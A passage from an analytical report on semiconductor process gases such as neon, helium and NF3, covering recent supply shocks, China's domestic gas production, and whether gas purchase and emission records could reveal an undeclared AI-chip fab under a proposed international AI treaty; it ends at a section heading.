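Two other changes in 2019 could have misled an observer into thinking the curbs had worked. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in value that year, but the fall began before the curbs and came mostly from a collapse in memory prices. SK hynix also announced in late July that it would start at least 15 percent fewer flash wafers than the year before. This was a real cut in production and it coincided with the curbs, but the company was responding to a glut of memory chips.

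### What a fab does with helium

Fabs probably have even fewer substitutes for helium than for neon. An etching chamber is under vacuum, so very little heat would pass from a hot wafer to the cooled plate beneath it. The tool therefore feeds helium, which conducts heat much better than most gases, into the narrow gap between them. Fabs also use helium to carry precursor vapours into deposition tools and to look for leaks. A technician sprays it around the outside of a joint, and a detector connected to the chamber picks up any atoms that get in.

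The head of Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, says that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium and that the whole fab would have to stop without it, according to *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

Helium is harder to recover than neon, which leaves the laser through one pipe at least 96 percent pure. Some of the helium behind a wafer leaks into the etching chamber, where it mixes with reaction products before the pumps dilute it with nitrogen. Helium sprayed on a joint drifts into the room, and Moody's sees virtually no chance of recycling it. Systems like Samsung's can recover some of the rest.

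Helium is also difficult to store. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269°C, and it slowly boils off because even the best container lets in some heat. Lichtenberg puts the storage limit at about 45 days. Yet Samsung and SK hynix reportedly started 2026 with enough to last through at least June. They can't have been relying only on liquid delivered before the war, so their stocks probably included compressed gas, helium held elsewhere by their suppliers, or deliveries already under contract. An inspector who asked a fab about its stocks would need to know which of these the fab was counting.

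### The loss of Qatari helium

Qatar made about 30 percent of the world's helium. Its Ras Laffan complex stopped work on 2 March 2026 after Iranian attacks, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked its usual export route. China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026) reports that three helium plants shut. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that Russia imposed export controls in April.

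Before this, helium supply exceeded demand. Moody's puts 2025 supply at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at 170 million. Losing 30 percent of supply would leave 129 million, 41 million short of a year's demand. A storage cavern that Linde opened in Texas in 2025 can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, enough to fill that gap for two years if it had been full. It had been open for less than a year, so it may have held much less.

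China banned helium exports on 10 July. Xinhua's *China imposes temporary export ban on helium* (2026) calls the measure temporary but gives no end date, and Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026) still listed Chinese curbs among the pressures on supply in late October. China imports more than 85 percent of its helium (Nurmamat, *Helium squeeze*, 2026), so the ban mainly kept imported gas in the country. It is weak evidence about Chinese fabs, and a rise in China's helium imports would not prove that fabs were using more either, because the government was also moving to build a national reserve.

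Taiwan was the most exposed of the big buyers, with nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports coming from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Wang found in the customs data that by July the United States had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. 财联社 reports that American helium exports rose by 70 percent after the war began.

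These data showed the change of supplier within months, so trade records can be a quick and useful way to follow a gas between countries. They are much worse for tracking neon, because the international customs code for rare gases other than argon combines it with helium, krypton and xenon. Chipmakers' total neon use in 2021 equaled only about 0.35 percent of the world's annual helium demand by volume, so a country could double its neon imports without visibly changing the combined total.

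### Tripled prices and no missing chips

Contract prices at first rose less than spot prices. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July. Spot prices had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026). 财联社 gives a range of $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, or $21 to $42 per cubic metre, which was below an earlier peak of more than $2,000 per thousand cubic feet.

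In 2023, the US chip industry told the government that a helium disruption would probably bring "shocks to the global semiconductor manufacturing industry", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *the global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. In March 2026, Hutcheson predicted in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* (2026) that the effect on chip sales would be negligible, because supply managers had prevented serious shortages in earlier disasters. His follow-up, *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (2026), found no measurable effect on sales or production ten weeks into the disruption.

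That was too early to be conclusive, since stocks could have covered the first few months, but later evidence supports him. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. In November, a chemist interviewed by Marketplace knew of no plants that had shut down. Polar said that one of its three suppliers had restricted its allocation, but that is not the same as a cut in production.

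SK hynix's record revenue doesn't rule out a small loss of output from the helium shortage. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that revenue rose 32 percent in a single quarter to 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion). No chipmaker can increase its wafer starts by a third in three months, so most of the rise must have come from higher prices and a more valuable mix of chips. That revenue does show why a memory maker would pay almost any price for helium in 2026.

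Chipmakers may also have been spared because other helium users went without. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, quote a Moody's analyst who cites the industry's ability to absorb high prices and Washington's interest in protecting chip supplies. A longer shortage could still hurt fabs. Some helium production and shipping resumed in the second half of the year, but Qatar has said that full recovery will take at least three years.

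### Why prices and output moved apart

| Shock | Supply affected | Price | Recorded trade | Chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon, 2014–15 | Late shipments from the source of 70% of chipmakers' neon | Estimates range from 1.6 to 20 times | Average value of Ukraine's exports rose a year late | Rose |
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Nearly all Japanese sales to South Korea for several months | No public price for chip-grade HF | Japanese exports fell to zero in August | No fall from lack of HF |
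| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Up about tenfold in China in March | Most countries did not record neon separately | Rose to a record |
| Helium, 2026 | About 30% of world supply | Tripled by October | US replaced Qatar as Asia's main source | No measurable fall |

Chipmakers buy almost as much gas at a high price as at a low one, because the gas costs so little compared with the chips. If a 10 percent price increase makes them use only half a percent less, the price has to nearly triple before demand falls enough to match a 5 percent drop in supply. A shortage that reduces chip production very little can therefore raise the price steeply. The price reflects the gap between supply and demand, so an observer can't use it to work out one without already knowing the other.

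These cases are weaker evidence about a fab that has no gas at all. In each one, companies could openly look for other suppliers, and governments mostly wanted them to succeed. A state under a coordinated embargo would have fewer sellers. But the 2019 curbs came from the main supplier of a material that fabs can barely store, and they still did not stop production. A cut in one country's sales is therefore not proof that a fab has closed.

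### What companies disclose in a shortage

Chipmakers have little reason to discuss their gas until a shortage worries investors and customers. Companies then start to describe their inventories, suppliers and costs. Polar published the number of its helium suppliers. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected the disruption to reduce its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights.

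An outsider can roughly estimate helium use from that. GlobalFoundries has sales of about $1.6 billion a quarter, so half a percentage point is about $8 million. If the price tripled to between $21 and $42 per cubic metre, it rose by $14 to $28. An extra cost of $8 million would mean the company uses between 290,000 and 570,000 cubic metres a quarter, or about 0.5 to 1 cubic metre for each of the roughly 600,000 wafers it ships.

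The estimate depends heavily on what the company pays for helium. If its contract price rose by only 30 percent, the same $8 million would correspond to nearly seven times as much helium. The cost might also include extra storage or freight. A regulator with access to the company's contracts could remove most of this uncertainty. A figure for helium per wafer would be useful for checking other fabs.

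Undeclared fabs publish no accounts, so finding one would depend more on the suppliers. A gas company that can't fill all its orders usually allocates supply based on past purchases and contracts. Its allocation list would show every direct customer, how much each normally buys, and which ones asked for more. A front company with a short history and an urgent need for laser-grade neon would stand out more in a shortage than when supply is plentiful. It might also have to approach several sellers at once, which gives more people a chance to notice it.

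Surplus deliveries are also harder to explain once a shortage has lasted long enough to use up stocks. Suppose a country's declared fabs use 10 million litres of neon a year and its suppliers deliver 11 million. Normally, the extra million could go into storage. If deliveries are still a million litres above declared use after a year of rationing, storage is a less convincing explanation, although some companies hoard gas when they expect a shortage to get worse.

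The state could respond by moving gas from a declared fab to the hidden one. The declared fab would then have to cut output, save gas or recycle more. Inspectors with access to its laser records could check whether it had received all the gas its supplier had delivered. A state with a large reserve could avoid the problem altogether.

Inspectors can't rely on wartime shortages to create these conditions, and JRC notes that earlier rare-gas shortages lasted no more than two years. Licensing can produce some of the same records without a shortage. When Japan replaced general licences with individual ones in 2019, exporters had to identify the buyer and intended use of each HF shipment. An agreement could require the same information for laser neon or hafnium precursors while approving ordinary orders quickly. This requirement would work only where the seller's government took part, and a state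 that made its own gas would not need an export licence.

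## What China's domestic gas production leaves visible

Outsiders would learn less from export licences about China than about almost any other chipmaking country, because China makes many of its own gases. Neon can go from a steelworks to a purifier to a fab within China without passing through customs. Outsiders then depend on what Chinese companies and authorities publish, mostly for investors and local regulators.

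### From steelworks to laser gas

China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year, around 90% of it in converters that need roughly 70 kilograms of oxygen per tonne. The air that supplies this oxygen contains about 3.7 billion litres of neon, six times what the world's chipmakers used in 2021, but most of the neon is not captured.

JRC reproduces a 2018 count in which China had 43 percent of the world's units for crude neon and 52 percent of the plants that purify it. There were fewer than 20 purification plants worldwide, so China had at most ten. Ukraine supplied around half the world's purified neon from far fewer plants, so the Chinese plants must have been much smaller or run further below capacity.

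Newer projects are larger. *中国电子气体产业发展报告* (2025), by the Chinese research institute Shenqitou, lists plans by Yingde Gases to make 116.75 tonnes of neon a year in Shaoxing and by Baoying Gas to make 5,800 cubic metres a month in Wuhu. Together they would produce about 200 million litres a year, a third of what chipmakers worldwide used in 2021. They would need all the neon from about nine oxygen units of the smallest profitable size, and China has many more than that.

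There is no reliable figure for China's current production. JRC notes that nobody publishes production data for rare gases, and market researchers disagree even about the world total. QYResearch's *Neon Gas* values the 2024 market at $46.7 million, while Global Market Insights gives $28.6 billion and 12,000 tonnes for 2025. The second estimate can't be right, because it would make neon worth more than four times as much as all the gases chipmakers buy, which Techcet puts at $6.3 billion.

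Prices are easier to find, and they suggest a surplus. During the 2022 spike, an industrial gas expert told Chinese state media that the country could now purify rare gases and that the war would raise prices only briefly, according to TechNode's *A brief look at China's rare gas market* (2022). The price rise was brief. Neon of 99.999 percent purity averaged 224 yuan (about $31) per cubic metre in October 2023, down 19 percent in a month, according to *气体行业月报* (2023), a monthly review by the broker Soochow Securities. Less pure neon had cost 400 yuan two years earlier, before the invasion. In December 2025, Shenqitou still described rare gases as the clearest case of oversupply from new Chinese capacity.

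China also exports neon, but its customs figures combine it with helium. South Korean import records are more useful, and JRC found that China was South Korea's dominant supplier of neon in 2019–2021. Some of the trade is in unrefined gas. Tang (2025) reports in *China's Zhongtai to Supply USD7 Million in Rare Gases* that a Chinese company agreed to send raw neon, krypton, xenon and helium to its joint venture with the Korean steelmaker POSCO. Foreign buyers may therefore have records of gas that China's statistics do not list separately.

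### NF3 and WF6

| Gas | Chinese supply | Chinese demand | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | No published total; about 200 million litres a year planned at two plants | About 90 million litres a year for chips | Plans from the companies; demand calculated from Techcet's 2021 world total and China's share of wafer capacity |
| NF3 | 24,000 tonnes made in 2023, from a capacity of 25,000 | 21,800 tonnes in 2023; 41,400 forecast for 2026 | Supply from a market researcher; 2023 demand calculated from output and trade; forecast from Peric's share prospectus |
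| WF6 | Capacity of about 4,000 tonnes a year in 2025 | 1,600 tonnes in 2022; 4,500 forecast for 2025 | Capacity mostly from companies; demand from Peric's filings |
| Helium | 775 tonnes made in 2024 | 4,808 tonnes in 2024 | Market researcher |

China made more than half the world's NF3 in 2023 and exported over seven times as much as it imported. The three dominant companies are Peric, which can make 11,000 tonnes a year, Nanda Optoelectronic (8,300) and Haohua (5,000). Foreign competition has also weakened. Mitsui Chemicals announced its exit in May 2025, and an explosion at a Kanto Denka plant that August removed about 3,700 tonnes of capacity.

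Chinese fabs probably use only a small part of this gas. They accounted for 15 percent of the world's wafers in 2021 and would have needed about 1,900 tonnes at 100 grams per wafer, or 3,800 tonnes at 200 grams. Panel and solar factories presumably take most of the rest, though fabs may also use more per wafer than these figures assume.

WF6 supply is tighter. Peric can make 2,230 tonnes a year, a joint venture with Japan's Central Glass 800, Haohua 700 and Kanto Denka's Chinese plant 300. Together that is 4,030 tonnes, less than the 4,500 tonnes of Chinese demand that Peric forecast for 2025. The forecast looks too high, though, because it would give China more than half of world consumption, which is more than its share of chipmaking would suggest. Peric was also selling shares, so it had reason to predict fast growth. It sold only 1,205 tonnes in 2024, including exports.

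Company claims should be read with similar care. Peric says its global "coverage" is 65 percent for NF3 and 70 percent for WF6, but its NF3 plants had less than a quarter of world capacity, so "coverage" can't mean market share. It may mean the proportion of chipmakers that buy anything from Peric.

### Whose laser mixtures have approval

Chipmakers prefer laser mixtures that the laser's manufacturer has approved, and at least two Chinese companies have such approvals.

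| Supplier | Approved by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Huate (华特气体) | ASML | By its stock-market listing in 2019 |
| Huate | Gigaphoton | By the end of 2025 |
| Kaimeite (凯美特气) | Cymer | 2 February 2023 |
| Kaimeite | Gigaphoton | 13 May 2025, valid until April 2030 |

Yicai Global's *China Kaimeite Surges After ASML Unit Endorses Newbie Chip Gases* reports the Cymer approval, which came when Kaimeite had been making chip gases for only three years. 华特气体's *2025 年度环境﹑社会和治理 (ESG) 报告* (2026) calls Huate the only Chinese company with several lithography mixtures approved by both ASML and Gigaphoton. That claim seems to conflict with Kaimeite's record, because Gigaphoton approved two of Kaimeite's mixtures and Cymer is owned by ASML.

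A laser maker's approval of a gas doesn't mean that chipmakers are buying it. 凯美特气 (Kaimeite) warns investors in *获得日本GIGAPHOTON株式会社合格供应商认证函的自愿性披露公告* (2025) that laser makers do not buy the gas themselves and that each chipmaker still has to test it. Kaimeite's specialty gas sales were only 12 million yuan ($1.7 million) in 2024, the year after Cymer's approval.

Even sales that small could include enough neon for a hidden fab. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month of the DUV-only 7 nanometre chip, and uses 0.1 litres of neon per exposure, needs about 1.8 million litres a year. At the October 2023 price, that much pure neon costs about 400,000 yuan, or $55,000. Blending would raise the cost, but probably not enough for a shareholder to notice.

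### What China still buys abroad

Helium is the clearest gap in China's domestic gas production. In the first eleven months of 2025, Qatar and Russia supplied 98 percent of China's helium imports by weight. Both sources ran into trouble in 2026. Cui and Zhang (2026), in *“黄金气体”战略刚需*, an analysis for the credit-rating agency Dagong, report that the domestic price rose by more than 490 percent in the first half of the year. China later banned helium exports. In late August, Li (2026), in *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*, still described the country as heavily dependent on imports.

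Despite that dependence, a hidden fab wouldn't have to import helium. It would use 120,000 to 240,000 cubic metres a year, based on the rough figure of 0.5 to 1 cubic metre per wafer derived from GlobalFoundries' costs. China's own wells produced 4.3 million cubic metres in 2024. The state could supply the fab from those wells and leave the imports to hospitals and declared fabs.

China's other shortages are mostly of high-purity gases. Shenqitou estimates that Chinese companies supply less than a quarter of the specialty gases the country's chipmakers use, and that foreign companies supply nearly all the critical gases for 7 nanometres and below. Huate says some of its products have reached 5 nanometre production, which suggests that the second estimate is slightly too high.

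China has a surplus of C4F6, which etches the deep holes in flash memory, but a shortage of the gas at 99.999 percent purity. By February 2025, it had added 1,375 tonnes of yearly capacity, more than the roughly 900 tonnes the whole world used in 2021. But most Chinese producers reach only 99.99 percent purity, and chipmakers depend almost entirely on imports and on foreign companies' plants in China for the 99.999 percent grade. That grade costs over 4 million yuan a tonne, compared with about 1.7 million for 99.9 percent gas in 2023.

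Silane is similar. Chinese solar factories used nearly 14,000 tonnes in 2024, while chipmakers used only about 300. Yet most of the chipmakers' silane came from abroad, because a fab can take two or three years to qualify a new supplier. China also imports many of the containers and pipes that keep gases at the highest purity.

These imports leave some records outside the state's control. Foreign-owned plants inside China do too, because Linde, Air Liquide or Kanto Denka would normally also hold sales records at headquarters. Beijing could order a local subsidiary to keep a customer secret, but the company's foreign managers might notice. Buying from a domestic supplier would be easier to keep secret, provided its gas was pure enough.

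### How a surplus hides a fab

Suppose China's declared fabs use 90 million litres of neon a year and the hidden fab adds 1.8 million. In one case, China's purifiers can make 200 million litres a year. In the other, they can make only 90 million, and nobody can import more. As in the earlier price example, a 10 percent price rise makes buyers cut their use by half a percent.

| | Surplus | Tight market |
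|---|---|---|
| Purifiers' capacity | 200 million litres | 90 million litres |
| Share of capacity in use without the hidden fab | 45% | 100% |
| Share of capacity in use with it | 46% | 100% |
| Neon left for declared fabs | 90 million litres | 88.2 million litres |
| Shortfall at declared fabs | None | 2% |
| Effect on price | None | About 50% higher |

When there is a surplus, a purifier runs slightly longer and no other customer loses any neon. In the tight market, declared fabs have to give up 2 percent of their neon, and they bid up the price before giving it up.

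Even then, the evidence would be ambiguous. The price of Chinese neon had already quadrupled when steelworks closed before the invasion of Ukraine, so a 50 percent rise would prompt questions but would not point to a fab. Declared fabs could also cover a 2 percent shortfall by recycling a little more. And if China kept exporting neon, it could divert 1.8 million litres from foreign buyers, who would see only a small drop in one supplier's deliveries.

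NF3 would be a weaker indicator. The hidden fab would use 24 tonnes, about 0.1 percent of China's 2023 consumption, so the price would rise by only about 2 percent even if every NF3 plant were already running at full capacity.

The plants are unlikely to be that busy. Peric's current NF3 capacity exceeds its 2024 sales by 2,600 tonnes, enough for more than a hundred such fabs. Chinese companies are also building plants for another 28,900 tonnes a year. If they finish them all, capacity will reach about 54,000 tonnes, compared with forecast demand of 41,400 for 2026. Shenqitou counts nearly a hundred electronic gas projects under construction or planned in China, and warns that capacity for some products will far exceed domestic or even world demand. Companies are overbuilding for commercial reasons, but the spare capacity would make it much easier to hide a fab's gas supply.

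### Records that never cross a border

Chinese gas companies still publish a good deal, but their revenue is a poor guide to tonnage when prices move sharply. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *STAR Market Releases Its First Half-Year Report* (2026) gives Peric's revenue for the first half of 2026 as 1.904 billion yuan, up 864 million yuan, or 83 percent. If Peric sold WF6 at its 2024 pace and received June's market price throughout, the higher price alone would have added about 700 million yuan, so most of the increase could have occurred without a surge in chipmaking.

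A single fab's purchases are also small beside these totals. Shenqitou reports that a fab starting 50,000 older 200-millimetre wafers a month buys 56 specialty gases for about 50 million yuan a year, or about half a percent of the 9.8 billion yuan national market in 2024. An advanced fab would spend more per wafer, but its purchases could still easily go unnoticed in national sales.

Customer lists are more promising. Peric names SMIC, the flash maker YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT among its buyers, and the glossary of 华特气体's *2025 年半年度报告* (2025) includes TSMC and SK hynix. Huate says it serves more than 90 percent of Chinese companies making chips on 200 and 300 millimetre wafers. Its private sales records would therefore list nearly all of them, and inspectors could compare the delivery addresses with declared sites. The public lists name only companies, not their buildings, so they would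 not reveal an extra production line at SMIC.

Environmental permits are tied to a location. Hubei Heyuan Gas planned a 50-tonne C4F6 unit in Yichang but dropped it in a permit change in November 2024, so the permits show even a unit that the company did not build. Fabs need permits too, and Chinese environmental assessments usually list the materials a factory will use each year. For a declared fab, inspectors could compare that list with actual deliveries.

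Tenders for on-site gas supply can reveal a fab before anyone builds its gas yard. Guanggang Gas says it won 41 percent of the capacity in new on-site projects for Chinese chip and display factories in 2024, so someone must have counted all the projects. Suppliers with shareholders also want to announce large contracts. Jinhong Gas has disclosed a contract worth 1.2 billion yuan with one chipmaker and another worth 1 billion yuan with a second.

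Aerial and satellite images show new gas plants, and data services such as Mysteel track NF3 projects by name. However, a new plant shows only that a company expects customers. Domestic price series reflect changes sooner but don't identify the buyer.

| Record | How a state could close it | What closing it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange filings | Exempt some sales as state secrets, or delist the supplier | Investors would notice a delisting at once, but might miss an exemption |
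| Customer lists | Let suppliers replace names with "Customer A" | Little, since companies already do this for commercial reasons |
| Environmental permits | Approve the project in secret | A large new industrial building with no published permit |
| Tenders | Award the contract directly | A gas yard that no supplier has announced winning |
| Plant construction | Expand inside an existing chemical works | Little from above, though the works would need more power and raw materials |
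| Price series | Order data services to stop publishing | The date of the order, and probably a shortage |

Closing any of these records nationwide would be conspicuous, and a government would rarely need to do it, because it could buy from an unlisted company. Yingde and Baoying, the two companies planning the large neon plants, are unlisted, so neither has to publish a half-year report. Missing permits and tenders would be easier to notice, because the fab and its gas yard would still be visible. Missing paperwork wouldn't prove a violation, since military and other sensitive factories may also have none, but it would give inspectors a short list of buildings to ask about.

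### Inspecting the purifiers instead of the border

Gas made and sold within China doesn't cross a border where it could be checked, but it comes from a few plants. China had at most about ten neon purifiers in 2018, and even if the number has doubled, inspectors could visit them all in a few weeks. For NF3, three companies own 97 percent of current capacity. An agreement could require each plant to declare its output and customers, which would cover the domestic sales that customs records miss.

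Meters alone would not be enough, because a purifier that makes 70 million litres of neon a year and loses 3 percent in processing can report 2.1 million litres as waste, which is more than the hidden fab needs. Inspectors would also have to track numbered cylinders from the filling station to the customer and back. The mixing plants are probably the best place to do this, because each blend is made for a type of laser and ordinary industrial buyers have no use for it.

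There are few plants for commercial reasons, though, and a government that ignored cost could build more. The hidden fab's 1.8 million litres are only 8 percent of the neon passing through one 1,000-tonne-a-day oxygen unit, so a small purifier at a single steelworks could supply the fab.

The fab could even get neon from its own nitrogen plant. A large flash fab uses 2,000 tonnes of nitrogen a day, and the air needed to make it contains at least 13 million litres of neon a year, seven times what the hidden fab's lasers use. A smaller fab with a quarter of that nitrogen supply would still have nearly twice the neon it needed. It would have to add a capture column, purifiers and blending equipment, and would lose some neon in the process. But no crude neon would have to enter the site, so inspecting the known purifiers would not reveal this supply.

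NF3 and WF6 are harder to make without being noticed. Neither comes from the air, and both require fluorine chemistry, corrosion-resistant equipment and a supply of raw materials. NF3 plants also appear to leak enough to show up in provincial emission maps. But the hidden fab would need only about 24 tonnes of NF3 a year, while the smallest current Chinese producer can make 300, and a 24-tonne unit would fit inside an existing fluorine works. Inspectors would be more likely to find it if the agreement gave them access to all fluorine plants rather than only to those that declare NF3.

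## A worked test: what one undeclared fab would add to each signal

Inspectors could enter China's gas plants only if an agreement gave them the right, and most proposals for AI agreements say little about materials. Article VI of the full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have an international technical body monitor chip factories and "key inputs to chip production", and would halt AI chip production at any plant the body couldn't track. The notes give EUV machines as an example of a key input and leave the monitoring methods to an annex. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests restricting materials, but its example is silicon wafers.

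*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of critical equipment and materials, with mandatory declarations and tamper-resistant records of every transfer. Its examples include Cymer's lasers and the process gases tungsten hexafluoride and disilane (a relative of silane), but not neon or NF3. It cites as a precedent the American rules on conflict minerals, under which companies already trace tungsten through audits and registries.

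*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including that one, into tables, none of which has a row for material inputs. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. They expect covert fabs to become feasible as dangerous AI needs less computing power, but to remain easier to find than the data centres that would use the chips.

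Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also consider a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build, and suggest that rules backed by whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Baker is more favourable to tracking them. He describes three ways a state could make chips secretly: in an undeclared fab, on undeclared machines in a declared fab, or by under-reporting a declared fab's output. He lists several checks for each, always including monitoring purchases or suppliers' sales.

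The case against covert fabs is strongest for a state that would have to start from nothing. China already makes 7 nanometre-class AI chips, so it would only have to hide an additional production line. The calculations below test how visible that line's gas would be.

### From wafers to AI chips

The test uses two hypothetical undeclared lines in China, one starting 2,000 wafers a month and the other 10,000. Both make 7 nanometre AI processors using only DUV lithography. Each processor is a single piece of silicon of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure, and about 60 fit on a wafer. At an assumed yield (the share of chips that work) of 20 to 70 percent, each wafer gives 12 to 42 good chips. The low end allows for rumours of poor yields on large Chinese chips, repeated in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis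 for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The draft treaty measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, the speed of Nvidia's H100 processor. A 7 nanometre chip of this size might be a third as fast.

| | 2,000 wafer starts a month | 10,000 wafer starts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Working AI chips a year | 290,000–1.0 million | 1.4–5.0 million |
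| H100-equivalents a year | 96,000–340,000 | 480,000–1.7 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately concealed data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even the smaller line could fill the largest such data centre in about a year. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and two to four wafers would yield that many.

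The processors also need high-bandwidth memory. If each processor uses 40 memory dies and a memory wafer yields 500, every logic wafer needs one to three memory wafers. A state that also made this memory in secret would use considerably more gas than the figures below show. It could avoid that extra use by stockpiling memory or diverting it from a declared plant.

### The gas those wafers need

The earlier estimates are 3.7 to 14.8 litres of neon per DUV-only wafer and 50 to 200 grams of NF3 per wafer. With remote plasma cleaning, 1.8 percent of the NF3 passes through the tools unreacted, and abatement then destroys between 0 and 99 percent of that.

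| Per year | 2,000 starts a month | 10,000 starts a month | China's total | Larger line's highest figure as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon used | 89,000–360,000 litres | 440,000–1.8 million litres | About 90 million litres (chips only) | 2% |
| NF3 bought | 1.2–4.8 tonnes | 6–24 tonnes | 21,800 tonnes (2023) | 0.1% |
| NF3 emitted | 0.2–86 kg | 1–430 kg | 1,530 tonnes (2021) | 0.03% |

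Recycling would lower the neon figures further. If the smaller line recovered 90 percent of its neon, it might buy only 9,000 litres a year, or one and a half of the 6,000-litre bottles that Fukuda mentions.

Two other figures allow a rough check on the emissions. US regulators use a default of 0.04 kilograms of NF3 per square metre of wafer to decide which fabs must report, according to J. J. Keller's *Table I-1 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2024). That is 2.8 grams per 300 millimetre wafer before abatement, within the 0.9 to 3.6 grams assumed here. The Belgian research centre imec (2025) models total greenhouse emissions of about 1,600 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for a wafer at the 2 nanometre node. NF3 has 17,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, according to IGDP's *F Gases Reduction Efforts and Perspectives in China* (2025), so even if all those emissions were NF3, they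 would amount to only 92 grams of the gas per wafer.

In the worst case, a line that uses 200 grams of NF3 per wafer, cleans entirely in situ and has no abatement would release 40 grams per wafer, or 4.8 tonnes a year at 10,000 wafer starts a month. Those 40 grams would be equivalent to nearly half of imec's total for a wafer, so a modern line is unlikely to emit that much.

### The smallest line that would stand out

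Suppose a line stands out if it adds to a national total at least twice that total's standard uncertainty. This test makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes that the observer knows exactly how much gas every declared factory uses or releases. Only the emissions total has a published uncertainty, which *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* gives as 200 tonnes (one standard deviation). For neon and NF3 purchases, the table uses assumed uncertainties of 10 percent and an optimistic 1 percent.

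| National total | Standard uncertainty | Smallest line that would stand out (wafer starts a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Neon, without recycling | 10% (assumed) | 100,000–410,000 |
| Neon, without recycling | 1% (assumed) | 10,000–41,000 |
| NF3 bought | 10% (assumed) | 1.8–7.3 million |
| NF3 bought | 1% (assumed) | 180,000–730,000 |
| NF3 emitted, without abatement | 200 tonnes (published) | 9–37 million |

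No single fab could reach the threshold in the last row, since the whole world starts only about 11 million wafers a month. Even the worst-case line, with in-situ cleaning and no abatement, would need about 830,000 wafer starts a month to stand out, roughly half the total for China's chip industry. Using the narrower range that Weng and colleagues give for China's emissions would lower these thresholds by about a third, too little to matter in practice.

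Neon is the best of the three signals, but nobody outside China knows the country's neon consumption to within 10 percent, let alone 1 percent. The larger line would be detectable only if it used neon at the highest assumed rate, recycled none, and operated in a country with almost perfect neon accounts.

Ordinary changes in NF3 trade are also much larger than the hidden line's purchases. Mysteel's *China nitrogen trifluoride capacity rises 32% YoY by Nov* (2025) reports exports of 552 tonnes in September 2025, 56 percent more than a year earlier. That increase of about 200 tonnes in one month is at least eight times what the larger line would buy in a year.

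### One year of data and five

Averaging five years of data with independent errors reduces the random uncertainty by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2. The uncertainty in NF3 emissions falls from 200 tonnes to 89, but the smallest line detectable from them would still need more than 4 million starts a month. For neon known to 1 percent, the threshold falls to between 4,500 and 18,000 starts a month. Five years of neon data this good might therefore reveal the larger line but not the smaller one. By then the larger line would have made 7 to 25 million AI chips.

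The real improvement would probably be smaller, because errors in a wind model or an emission factor repeat every year. Legitimate growth could also hide an undeclared line's emissions. Weng and colleagues' figures imply that China's NF3 emissions grew by an average of 115 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2021, about 270 times the most that the larger line would release with remote cleaning.

Five years of data help much more when inspectors are checking one site. A fab can explain excess deliveries by saying that it filled its storage tanks, but it can fill them only once. If the tanks hold one month's supply, filling them accounts for 8 percent of one year's purchases but less than 2 percent of five years' purchases.

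### A separate secret fab

Inspectors would have to look for individual sales, because national totals would not reveal either line as a separate fab. If an NF3 cylinder holds 20 kilograms, the smaller line needs 60 to 240 a year. Without recycling, it also needs 15 to 59 bottles of neon a year, or about one a week at most. Orders of this size are ordinary for a gas company, but a customer that buys laser neon, NF3 and etching gases without a declared fab would be unusual.

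A single supplier might sell only one of these gases, so an inspector would have to combine several suppliers' customer lists. The register proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues could do this if it included neon and NF3. A state could evade the register by routing the gas through a declared fab's account or by getting it from a producer the state controls.

Baker would combine suppliers' sales data with satellite images and other intelligence, then settle any suspicion with a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the site. The history of nuclear inspections supports starting with intelligence. Baker counts four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigation began. The fourth was Iraq, where the IAEA had exceptional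 powers after the Gulf War.

Purchase records became useful once the IAEA had a suspect. Syria told the agency that one material was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but its use was listed in the shipping documents as acid filtration. Gas invoices could expose a false explanation in the same way, for instance if a supposed display factory had bought a laser blend that no display laser uses.

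### A hidden line in a declared fab

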